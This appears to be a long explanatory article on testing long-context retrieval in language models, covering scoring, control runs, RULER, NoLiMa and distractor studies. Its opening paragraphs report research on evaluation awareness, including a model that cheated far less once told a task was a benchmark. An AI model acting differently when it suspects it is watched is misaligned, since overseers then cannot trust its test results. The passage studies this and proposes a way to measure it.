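Such remarks reveal only part of a model's awareness of being tested. In April 2026, Anthropic also examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises that part of the card, reports that in behavioural audits the model showed signs of awareness only internally in 6.5% of turns, only in its words in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Excluding the unclear turns, someone who read only the replies would have missed about 86% of the turns with signs of awareness.

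Later cards show no sign of the problem fading. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Anthropic also found significant rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

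In the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the tested model in 43% of audit transcripts, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little idea of how large the effect on behaviour was or in which direction it went.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

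All of these findings concern behavior in safety tests and tasks that invite cheating, so they do not show that awareness of being tested changes recall. Awareness could change recall if a model searched more carefully in an obvious test than it would for an ordinary user. A tester could easily check this with Peralice's method, by adding a line to half of the prompts saying that this is a retrieval test and comparing the scores.

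### Scoring the reply

A correct answer can appear as a red cell if the scoring method marks it wrong. Exact match is the strictest method and passes a reply only if it is identical to the expected answer. Target-string recall looks for the expected answer anywhere in the reply. A model acting as judge compares the meaning of the reply with the correct answer. The table applies each method to four replies where the correct answer is 48213.

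| Reply | Exact match | Target string | A careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The pass key is 48213. | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 48,213 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The pass key is either 48213 or 59170. | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Exact match mostly makes the error in the second row, failing a model that gives the right number in a full sentence. Telling the model to reply with the number alone helps, but the score then partly measures whether the model follows that instruction. Searching the reply for the target string avoids this problem, but it also passes a reply that lists every number in the haystack or mentions the right number only to reject it. Rules that take the first number in the reply catch some of these cases, but they would read "I found 1 pass key: 48213" as an answer of 1.

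A judge handles rewording better but makes mistakes that are harder to predict. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used GPT-5-mini to grade 26,160 answers, instructing it to give one point for a fully correct answer and nothing for a partly correct one. A person who could not see its grades then marked 60 of the answers and agreed with it on 59. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili report that disagreement arose mainly over long, partly correct answers, which the judge failed and a person might have given some credit. The judge was following its instructions in these cases, so the disagreement came at least as much from the rubric as from the judge.

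The audit covered only 60 answers, so its one disagreement is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9%. Only 20 of those answers involved plain retrieval of a stated fact. The judge also came from the same model family as one of the four models it graded, so that model's answers are worth checking separately.

Scoring errors matter most when a model is nearly perfect. Let r be the share of replies that are truly right, m the share of right replies that the scorer fails, and f the share of wrong replies that it passes. The reported score is then

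score = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Suppose a model answers correctly 99.5% of the time, and the scorer marks 1% of correct replies wrong but never passes an incorrect one. The reported score is 98.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded failures are scoring errors. A thousand trials produce only about 15 failures, so the tester can read them all.

When reading the replies, it helps to sort them into correct answers, incorrect answers and admissions of not knowing, as Anthropic did in its tests of factual knowledge. A model that scores 80% because it declined 20 questions out of 100 needs a different prompt, or perhaps just a follow-up question. A model that confidently gave 20 wrong answers is far more dangerous to rely on.

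### Control runs

Some causes of failure don't show in the replies, so a tester needs extra runs to find them. Each run below leaves out part of the normal prompt.

| Run | What the model receives | Expected result | Likely causes of any other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question, without haystack or needle | No correct answer | The model knows or can guess the answer |
| No needle | The question and the full haystack | The model reports that the information is missing | The filler suggests an answer, or the model invents one |
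| Needle alone | The question and the needle in a short input | A correct answer | The question is unclear, the model refuses, or the scorer rejects good answers |

The question-only run takes the least compute. If the needle is a random code, a correct answer almost certainly means that the test script has a mistake, such as accidentally including the needle in the prompt.

The no-needle run answers the objection to Anthropic's added words if it uses exactly the same prompt as the main test. It also needs a different scorer, because a script that looks for the planted code will find nothing whether the model declined properly or made up another code. The tester has to count refusals directly, which is easy if the model declines with a fixed phrase such as "Not mentioned in the text or story".

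The wording of the prompt also affects this control. ChatGPT-5-mini failed about a quarter of the questions about missing facts under the standard prompt, which asked for the most logical inference and did not mention the option of declining. A high score on this control is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses every question scores 100%, as Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out. The tester should report the score next to recall from the same prompt, so that readers can see how much recall the model lost in avoiding invented answers.

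The needle-alone run gives the oracle baseline. If a model answers 95% of the questions from the needle alone and 76% from the full haystack, it has kept 80% of its baseline accuracy. Only the 19-point drop can be due to the haystack.

However, this control can miss refusals caused by a mismatch between the needle and the filler. A sentence about pizza is not out of place by itself, so a model may answer here and still refuse in the full test. Adding a page or two of the same filler restores the mismatch while keeping the search easy. If the model refuses at that length, the mismatch is the likely cause. Claude 2.1 would probably have passed even this version, since it did well on Kamradt's shorter texts.

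As a last check, the tester can repeat the failed long prompts, adding only a request to quote the most relevant passage before answering. If the model now produces the needle, it could reach the information all along, and the original red cell came from the prompt or the model's caution. If it quotes something else, a retrieval failure is much more likely. The tester should also repeat some of the successful prompts with the same addition, because a few answers will change between runs by chance.

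## Adding needles and distractors

When a model finds a single needle almost every time, a tester can make the search harder by planting several needles or adding distractors. Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA did both in RULER, a set of 13 tasks that a script can generate at any input length.

### RULER's retrieval tasks

Each RULER needle pairs a key with a value. In "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", the key is "long-context" and the value is 12345. The question at the end of the prompt gives a key, and the model must return the matching value. Hsieh and colleagues chose this pattern over Kamradt's sandwich sentence because it extends easily to many needles.

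| Task | Needles in the text | The question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | long-context: 12345 | The number for long-context | 12345 |
| Many keys | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The number for long-context | 12345 |
| Many values | long-context: 12345; long-context: 54321 | All numbers for long-context | 12345 and 54321 |
| Many queries | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The numbers for long-context and large-model | 12345 and 54321 |

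The basic test has a single needle. With many keys, only one needle answers the question and the rest are distractors, so a model that returns the first magic number it finds will often be wrong. With many values, every needle has the right key, and the model must return all of their values. With many queries, the question lists several keys, and the model must return the value for each.

RULER's standard settings turn these four tasks into eight. Three use a single needle: a number in the repeated sentences about green grass, a number in Paul Graham's essays, and a 32-digit identifier in the essays. Three use many keys. The easiest adds three distractors to the essays, while the other two fill the haystack with needles, much like the older line retrieval and key-value retrieval tests. The many-values and many-queries tasks each use four needles.

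Hsieh and colleagues also guarded against refusals by ending each prompt with the opening words of an answer, as Anthropic had done for Claude 2.1. They then searched the reply for the expected strings.

### Tracing, counting and question answering

The other five tasks require more than looking up a value. In variable tracking, the text contains scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345. The standard version links five variables in a chain.

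Two tasks require counting. In one, the model gets a long list of words and must name the ten that appear 30 times each, while all the others appear three times. In the other, it must name the three most frequent made-up words in a text where word frequencies fall off steeply, roughly as they do in real language. A model cannot answer either question by finding one sentence, because the evidence is spread throughout the input.

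The last two tasks use real questions from SQuAD and from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. The paragraphs with the answer are placed among other paragraphs from the same dataset.

Hsieh and colleagues started with 18 task versions, ran eight open models on them, and dropped versions whose scores rose and fell together. They also kept to tasks that most models handled decently at 4,000 tokens, so that a lower score at 64,000 would reflect the added length. A high score at 4,000 tokens is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is weak evidence of a model's general ability on short texts.

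A full run uses 500 examples per task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, for a total of 39,000 prompts and about 1.6 billion input tokens. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $4,900 per model.

### Effective length

Effective length is the longest input at which a model still scores above a stated threshold. For RULER, the score is the average over all 13 tasks, and the threshold is 85.6%, which Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, scored at its maximum input length of 4,000 tokens. A model is therefore said to handle 64,000 tokens if it scores higher at that length than Llama 2 7B did at 4,000.

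GPT-4, in its preview version of November 2023, gives a worked example.

| Input length (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score | 96.6 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Distance from 85.6 | +11.0 | +10.7 | +9.6 | +7.6 | +1.4 | −4.4 |

GPT-4 passes at 64,000 tokens and fails at 128,000, so its effective length is 64,000, half of its context window.

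RULER also has two weighted averages. One gives more weight to long inputs, with weights rising from 1 to 6:

(1 × 96.6 + 2 × 96.3 + 3 × 95.2 + 4 × 93.2 + 5 × 87.0 + 6 × 81.2) / 21 = 89.0

The other reverses the weights to favour short inputs:

(6 × 96.6 + 5 × 96.3 + 4 × 95.2 + 3 × 93.2 + 2 × 87.0 + 1 × 81.2) / 21 = 94.1

The choice of weights can change a model's rank. GLM4 9B, a small Chinese model, scored 83.1 at 128,000 tokens, higher than GPT-4, but was weaker on short inputs. It ranked third of 17 models with the rising weights and sixth with the falling ones. A company that knows how long its documents are can instead weight the scores by how often each length occurs.

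The threshold is arbitrary, and a small change to it can double or halve a model's effective length. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.4 at 32,000 tokens and 84.7 at 64,000, where it missed the threshold by 0.9 points. Its effective length is therefore 32,000 tokens, half of GPT-4's. Both models would have an effective length of 64,000 if the threshold were 84.5, and 32,000 if it were 87.2.

Such a small miss could also be due to chance. Each score averages 6,500 examples, which gives a standard error of up to 0.45 points, and the threshold comes from a run of the same size. The gap is exaggerated further because each tested length is double the previous one. If scores fall in a straight line between tested lengths, Llama 3.1 8B crosses the threshold at about 53,000 tokens and GPT-4 at about 79,000, which makes GPT-4's effective length about one and a half times as long rather than twice as long.

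An average over 13 tasks can also hide near-complete failure on some of them. A model that scored 100% on eleven tasks and 6.4% on the other two would still average 85.6%.

The measure penalises models that score low on short inputs, even if their scores fall little as the input grows. LWM, a 7-billion-parameter model built for inputs of a million tokens, scored 82.3 at 4,000 tokens, so its effective length is below 4,000. At 128,000 tokens it still scored 65.0, compared with 53.7 for Qwen2 72B, whose effective length is 32,000. Reports of effective length should therefore include the threshold and the score at every length.

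### How Yi-34B failed

Hsieh and colleagues examined the wrong answers of Yi-34B, an open model with a claimed window of 200,000 tokens. The model found ordinary words and numbers almost perfectly. It did worse with 32-digit identifiers, and on inputs above 128,000 tokens it sometimes left off some of the digits. In those cases it found the right place but copied the value incorrectly, which a tester can see only by reading the replies.

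Distractors lowered accuracy more. When distractor needles filled the haystack, Yi's accuracy at 256,000 tokens was about 40 points lower than with a single needle. Yi often returned a value that appeared near the correct one in the text, so it seems to have located the target roughly but not exactly. However, 256,000 tokens exceeds Yi's claimed context window, which may explain part of the drop.

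Asking for eight values instead of one lowered accuracy by about 15 points. When several values shared a key, Yi often repeated some of them and left out others.

On the counting task with common words, the prompt included one solved example. At 128,000 tokens, Yi copied more than 80% of its output from that example, although it never did this on short inputs. Without the example, it copied the beginning of the input instead. Mistral 7B sometimes answered with "the", "an" and "a", which are common in English but were not the common words in the list.

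On the real questions, Yi's accuracy fell towards its accuracy without any documents, and some of its answers were unrelated to the question. Invented needles show this kind of failure less clearly, because a model has not learned the answers in training.

### Gemini's missing answers

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best scores of the 17 models that Hsieh and colleagues tested, with 94.4 at 128,000 tokens. The Jamba team at AI21 Labs (2024) reported in *Jamba-1.5* that it could not reproduce these scores "despite much effort". The team read Gemini's replies and found that the model often refused or gave no answer. The team suggested that Google had changed the model since the original run, which used a preview version.

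In its table, the team kept the original Gemini scores up to 128,000 tokens and added its own result of 65.1 at 256,000. The scores come from different runs and probably from different versions of the model, so the gap between them isn't good evidence of a collapse between the two lengths. The report also doesn't include the number of refusals, so it is unclear how much of the low score they explain.

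The Jamba team had an interest in the outcome, since it describes its own models as the only ones with a confirmed effective length of 256,000 tokens. Its explanation is still plausible, given how much refusals had lowered Claude 2.1's score. Anyone who tests a model over the internet should record the exact version and the date, because the company that runs the model can change it at any time.

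### Newer models

RULER's original scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, which are far behind current ones. The scores are now mainly useful for showing how the test works.

Models from 2025 can handle long inputs very well when the filler is harmless. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next-80B trivia questions from TriviaQA, each with a passage containing the answer. With repetitive filler around the passage, the model answered 99.5% correctly at both 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. When misleading passages replaced the filler, it answered 93.5% correctly at 4,000 tokens and 87.0% at 128,000. The model may have learned some answers in training, so these scores may overstate how well it used the text.

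Li and colleagues found that two 2025 reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, still did poorly when much of the text mattered to the answer, even with fairly short inputs. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning on questions about long documents and found that its answers got worse as the input grew to 256,000 words. Harder tests with several needles include OpenAI's MRCR, which hides near-identical requests in a long conversation.

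### Placing several needles

A tester who plants several needles has to decide how far apart to put them. In Kamradt's code, the tester chooses the depth of the first needle and the script spreads the others over the rest of the text. Volcengine's *压力测试LLMs*, a Chinese guide to the code, gives the rule:

spacing = (100 − depth of the first needle) / number of needles

Ten needles starting at 40% depth are therefore (100 − 40) / 10 = 6 percentage points apart, at 40%, 46%, 52% and so on up to 94%.

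Under this rule, moving the first needle also changes the spacing between needles. With ten needles, moving the first from 0% to 90% shrinks the spacing from 10 percentage points to 1. A change in the score could then come from the later position or the closer spacing. The rule also puts most needles in the later part of the text. If the first of the ten is at 40%, their average depth is 67%, so the test could miss a weakness near the beginning. Placing each needle at a random depth and recording its position avoids both problems.

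*Multi Needle in a Haystack* (Gola, 2024), a post for the software company LangChain, used Kamradt's code to plant 1, 3 or 10 secret pizza ingredients in texts of 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. GPT-4 found a smaller share of the ingredients when there were more of them or when the text was longer. In one trial at 24,800 tokens, it named only the last four of the ten ingredients in the text.

Gola concluded that GPT-4 tends to miss needles near the start of long texts, as Kamradt had found with one needle. With ten needles, the problem began at about 25,000 tokens instead of 73,000. But GPT-4 was asked only for "the secret ingredients", not told how many there were. It may have stopped at four because that is a plausible number of ingredients for a pizza. Asking for all ten would help show whether it stopped early or failed to find the rest.

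### Scoring several needles

With several needles, a tester can report the share found or the share of trials in which the model found all of them. These figures can be far apart. If a model finds each needle 98% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all ten with probability

0.98^10 = 0.817

or about 82% of the time. To find all ten in 98% of trials, it would need to find each one about 99.8% of the time.

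Misses in the same trial are often not independent. A model that refuses to answer misses all ten needles, and one that neglects the beginning of the text misses several together. In Gola's example, four hits placed at random among ten positions would fall on exactly the last four only about once in 210 trials.

If we don't assume that misses are independent, a model that recalls each of ten needles in 98% of trials could recall all ten in anywhere from 80% to 98% of trials. The rate is 98% if it misses every needle in the same 2% of trials, and 80% if it never misses more than one needle in a trial. Testers should count complete answers directly instead of estimating their rate from the average.

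Kinderman and colleagues report both kinds of score for a system that searches Wikipedia for the passages needed to answer a question. On HotpotQA, it found 81.3% of the needed passages on average and all of them for 72.9% of questions. If each question needed two passages and misses were independent, the second figure would be about 66%, so the misses tended to occur together. On MuSiQue, which has harder questions that need several facts, the system found 32.7% of the passages on average and all of them for 13.8% of questions. The score for finding all the passages is more useful to someone who needs every relevant clause in a contract.

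Neither score penalises wrong extra answers. If the haystack contains a hundred numbers and the model lists them all, it gets full marks because the four correct ones are among them. A simple remedy is to count only as many answers as there are needles.

### Following a thread of needles

*Needle Threading* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, used this remedy in a study of 17 models. Its haystacks were key-value lists of random identifiers, as in *Lost in the Middle*, at 12 lengths from about 1,000 to 630,000 tokens. For most models, Roberts and colleagues averaged results over five sets of haystacks.

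They first asked for the values of up to 25 listed keys. For the stronger models, the number of keys made little difference, but input length mattered a lot. It also hardly mattered whether the pairs were next to each other or scattered.

They then marked certain keys with a special character, such as an asterisk, and asked for the values of all marked keys, without naming the keys or saying how many there were. Accuracy was lower and fell further as the number of scattered needles grew, but models did better when the marked pairs were next to each other.

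This difference may help explain why GPT-4 did so badly in Gola's test. Gola's question did not list the needles, so the model had to recognise each one and decide when to stop. A tester who wants to imitate a search for all safety warnings in a manual should use this kind of question. Listing the keys makes the task more like looking up ten known customers in a database.

In the threading task, the value of one pair is the key of another. The model receives the first key and must follow the links to the final value. If the list pairs A with B, B with C, and C with D, a model given A should answer D. Roberts and colleagues used threads of 2 to 25 steps and placed each successive link later in the list, earlier, or at random.

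Accuracy was far lower than on the other tasks and fell with every increase in thread length. Errors add up along a thread, so a model needs about 94% accuracy per step to complete five steps 75% of the time, and about 99% to complete 25 steps as often. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the links ran forward through the text. A model processes the list from start to end, so on a forward thread it has already processed the earlier link when it reaches the next one.

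Following several threads at once added little difficulty, so the difficulty lies mostly in the number of steps. In a list of about 20,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well with 25 three-step threads as with a few, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got gradually worse as threads were added. The prompts did not ask the models to reason step by step. Current reasoning models would probably do much better because they can write down each link before looking for the next.

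#### A different effective length for each task

Roberts and colleagues also calculated effective lengths, but separately for each task and with an accuracy threshold of 75%. They estimated accuracy between the tested points and traced the contour where it drops to 75%. For a single needle, they took the shortest context length on that contour at any depth, so the effective length reflects the needle position where the model does worst.

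They measured length in characters because models split identifiers into very different numbers of tokens. One pair takes about 50 tokens for GPT-4o and 75 for Gemini 1.5. The table gives some of their results in thousands of characters.

| Model | Context window | One needle | Ten listed keys | Ten marked keys | Five-step thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 214 | 214 | 214 | 14 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 309 | 169 | 309 | 121 | 4 |
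| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,236 | 132 | 294 | 44 | 0 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 295 | 295 | 295 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 214 | 14 | 22 | 34 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to handle ten needles better than one because only the single-needle score uses the needle depth where the model did worst.

Jamba 1.5 Large used its full window on RULER, but its effective length in this test was 3% of the window with ten marked keys. Llama 3.1 8B had an effective length of 32,000 tokens on RULER and about 8,000 in this test with one needle. Every other pair in this test's list was a distractor, whereas most RULER tasks have few distractors or none. Both results are correct for their own task and threshold, so "an effective length of 32,000 tokens" means little without a description of the task.

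### How many distractors it takes

By 2025, studies had firmly established that distractors lower accuracy, and Chroma had found that they do more harm in longer inputs. Gao and colleagues tested how the harm depends on the share of the text that is distractors. For each real question, they gave models one passage with the answer and filled the rest of the input with other passages of about the same size. They found the misleading passages by searching Wikipedia for the question's topic and using a language model to remove any that contained the answer.

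The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at 128,000 tokens. The remaining passages were the repetitive text about green grass.

| Share of misleading passages | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 87.0 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 82.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 77.5 |

The first tenth of the misleading passages caused 14.5 points of Llama 3.1 8B's 25-point loss, or 58%. An input of this size holds roughly a thousand passages, so that tenth is about a hundred passages. (Gao and colleagues' text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5-7B, but their tables give about 63% for that model.)

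The pattern is weaker in some results for Qwen3-Next-80B. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the first tenth accounted for only 22% of its loss. Each score comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of about two to three points, so the exact shares are uncertain.

#### Why the first few matter most

Gao and colleagues explain the pattern through attention. A model divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens it has read, so the passage with the answer has to compete with everything else. Suppose that a token in a misleading passage attracts r times as much attention as a token of filler, and that misleading passages make up a share p of the other text. In a long input, the attention left for the right passage, relative to a text with only filler, is then roughly

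1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

Gao and colleagues measured an average r of about 340 in the small group of attention components that do most of the retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B. The right passage keeps only about 3% of its original attention at p = 10%, and 0.3% at p = 100%. Nearly all the loss occurs by p = 10% because the misleading passages already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to the wrong text.

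The formula fits the shape of the results but not their size. The model's attention on the right passage fell by 97%, yet it still answered 72.5% of the questions, so it evidently needs only a little attention to find the answer. It could probably also answer some of those questions from its training.

#### Whether removing distractors helps

If the first few distractors cause most of the harm, removing only some of them should help very little. Gao and colleagues tested this with inputs of about 131,000 tokens. In one version, 80% of the passages were misleading, and the researchers removed only those. In the other, 80% were random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only the random ones. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both versions as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, so almost all of the improvement came from the shorter input. Removing misleading passages clearly helped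 more only at 27,000 tokens, when only 3% of the remaining text was misleading.

A tester can use this to choose which percentages of misleading passages to compare. Runs at 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% would show where accuracy begins to fall, while comparing 50% with 100% would reveal little. The total length has to be the same in every run.

The type of distractor matters as well as the number. Kinderman and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share no key words. They added either passages that a search system had picked as relevant or the same number of random passages, and always kept the passage with the answer in the input. The retrieved passages lowered accuracy more, and the gap grew with the number of passages.

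Random filler can therefore make a model look better than it will be in a product that searches a company's files, because the search fills the input with text that resembles the answer. Kinderman and colleagues also varied how many passages their system passed to the model. Accuracy rose at first, because the answer was more likely to be among the passages, and then fell because of the additional distractors.

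## Removing the shared words between question and needle

In most of the tests so far, the question repeats words from the needle. For example, Li and colleagues' question about the legendary item and the needle that answers it both contain "Emerald Island", so a text search for that name would find the answer. Such literal matches make the basic test easy because attention lets a model link a word in the question to the same word earlier in the text. The model can then locate the needle without working out what either sentence means.

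RULER's multi-key tasks add distractor needles, but the key in the question still appears word for word in the right needle. Real questions often share fewer words with the text that answers them. Someone who asks whether a supplier can walk away from a deal may need a clause headed "termination for convenience", which shares no useful word with the question.

### How NoLiMa works

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. Each needle gives one fact about a character, and the answer is always the character's name. The model has to use background knowledge to connect the question to the needle.

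| Part of the test | Text | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. | |
| One-hop question | Which character has been to Dresden? | The opera house is in Dresden |
| Two-hop question | Which character has been to the state of Saxony? | The opera house is in Dresden, and Dresden is in Saxony |

Searching the text for "Dresden" would find nothing. Other needles rely on everyday knowledge instead of geography. In one, a character has been vegan for years. The one-hop question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question replaces "fish-based meals" with "brandade", which the model has to recognise as a fish dish.

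The needles also come in a version with the landmark before the name. Modarressi and colleagues placed each of the 58 question-needle pairs at 26 depths in five haystacks of shuffled book passages, which gives 58 × 26 × 5 = 7,540 prompts at each context length.

The filler needs more care here than in the basic test. If a book mentions Dresden, the literal match with the question draws the model to the wrong sentence. Modarressi and colleagues therefore searched the books for words similar in meaning to the key words of the questions, using an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are close together when meanings are similar. They read the passages containing these words and removed the misleading ones. They then had a language model read the books in short pieces and flag anything that seemed to answer a question, and they checked the flagged passages by hand. They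 also chose character names that did not occur in the books.

### Scores relative to short inputs

NoLiMa defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which the model keeps at least 85% of its base score, which is its accuracy on inputs of about 250 to 1,000 tokens. RULER instead uses the same fixed score as the threshold for every model.

GPT-4.1 has a base score of 97.0, so its threshold is 0.85 × 97.0 = 82.5. It scored 84.9 at 16,000 tokens and 79.8 at 32,000, so its effective length is 16,000 tokens, compared with an advertised context window of a million. The table gives a selection of the scores published on Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* code page.

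| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 79.8 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 95.7 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 8,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 77.6 | 61.7 | 45.7 | 29.8 | 4,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 2,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 | 48.2 | 2,000 |
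| Llama 4 Scout | 81.7 | 50.8 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 21.6 | 1,000 |
| Command R+ | 90.9 | 66.3 | 39.5 | 21.3 | 7.4 | Under 1,000 |

Of the 12 models in the original study, 10 had lost more than half of their base score by 32,000 tokens. Including the models that Adobe Research added by June 2025, the count was 18 of 22. Llama 4 Scout has an advertised window of 10 million tokens, but its effective length on this test is 1,000 tokens.

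A relative threshold can give a lower-scoring model a longer effective length. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at every length in the table, but its effective length is half of Claude's. At 4,000 tokens, Llama needed 82.7 to pass and got 81.5, while Claude needed 74.4 and got 77.6. Someone choosing between the two should compare their scores at the length they plan to use. Effective length is better for judging how much a given model's score drops as inputs get longer.

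### Have reasoning models closed the gap?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which could help here. If it lists Dresden's landmarks, it produces the words "Semper Opera House", which match the needle. By July 2025 Adobe Research had published results for several such models on NoLiMa-Hard, the ten pairs that were most difficult for earlier models.

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
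|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 54.5 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.3 | 55.5 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason in steps | 97.1 | 73.0 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 74.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 99.6 | 57.4 | 20.2 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 73.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped Llama a lot at 4,000 tokens and hardly at all at 32,000. The best reasoning models of mid-2025 still missed about four in ten of these questions at 32,000 tokens, although they answered nearly all of them on short inputs. These scores don't represent performance on the full test, because the ten pairs were chosen because models failed on them.

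Newer frontier models do much better, at least on the easier questions. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to also require cited evidence. On one-hop questions about everyday knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%, GPT-5 94% and GPT-4.1 81% at a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Each score is based on only 16 needle placements, so GPT-5 missed just one. The best models have probably nearly closed the gap when one simple association links the question to the needle, but there is less evidence for the hardest pairs.

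Small open models still score much lower when the question and needle share few words. *MiniCPM-SALA* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested its 9-billion-parameter model and several rivals on both RULER and NoLiMa. At 128,000 tokens, MiniCPM-SALA scored 89.4 on RULER and 23.9 on NoLiMa, while Qwen3-8B scored 71.7 and 11.3. A company that chose either model for its RULER score could find that the model retrieves far less reliably when users phrase questions in their own words.

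### Does the test measure retrieval or knowledge?

A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail the Dresden question at any context length. Chroma raised this objection in its study *Context Rot*, which counted 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs (42 of 58) as requiring outside knowledge. On this view, NoLiMa tests both retrieval and outside knowledge, and you can't tell from a low score which one the model lacked.

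The objection has much less force for models with high base scores. GPT-4o got 99.3% right on short inputs, so it knew the facts and could draw the inferences. Its score still fell by 30 points when the text grew to 32,000 tokens, although the facts it needed were the same. The objection is stronger for weaker models. Gemma 3 4B had a base score of 73.6, so it missed about a quarter of the questions even on short inputs. Such a model's raw score is a poor measure of retrieval unless the base score is reported with it, and many papers that use NoLiMa leave the base score out.

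Modarressi and colleagues have evidence against a subtler version of the objection, that length might disrupt the inference and leave the search intact. When they asked directly which character lives next to the opera house, Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to perfect at 32,000 tokens. They also asked the Dresden question with a short list of names that included the right one. The model still had to make the inference, but it had names to look for, and its accuracy rose considerably. Some of that gain comes from lucky guesses, which are more likely with a short list, but guessing alone would not raise the score very far.

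*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the question to adjust how a model encodes token positions. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32,000. Changing the position encoding doesn't add knowledge about the world, so the model must already have had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it had been failing.

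Search and knowledge may not be completely separable. To find the needle by meaning, a model has to recognize that "Semper Opera House" is relevant to "Dresden", and a weak association may be enough among 250 tokens but not among 32,000. NoLiMa is therefore best understood as a test of finding by meaning that requires some prior knowledge, and the main result is how far a model's score drops from its base score.

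### Chroma's *Context Rot*

Chroma tried to remove outside knowledge from the test entirely. In July 2025 it published experiments on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Qwen3. The models refused to attempt the task in only 69 of the 194,480 calls made for its needle tests.

Chroma sells retrieval software. Its database picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything, which is more attractive if long prompts work badly. Two of the study's three listed authors are Chroma cofounders, and one of those two is its chief executive. The company did publish its code, and Modarressi and colleagues had already reached a similar main result. Chroma's commercial interest is a better reason to be careful with the study's advice, which is to manage closely what goes into a prompt, than with its measurements.

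#### Similarity of question and needle

NoLiMa sorts needles into those that share words with the question and those that don't. Chroma treated similarity as a matter of degree. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers **q** and the needle into a list **n**, and their cosine similarity is

similarity = (**q** · **n**) / (|**q**| |**n**|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. Chroma averaged the value over five embedding models to limit the effect of any one model's quirks.

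The question for the haystack of Graham's essays was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and others more vaguely. Their similarity to the question ranged from 0.445 to 0.775. Another eight needles, for a question about search technology in scientific papers, ranged from 0.521 to 0.829.

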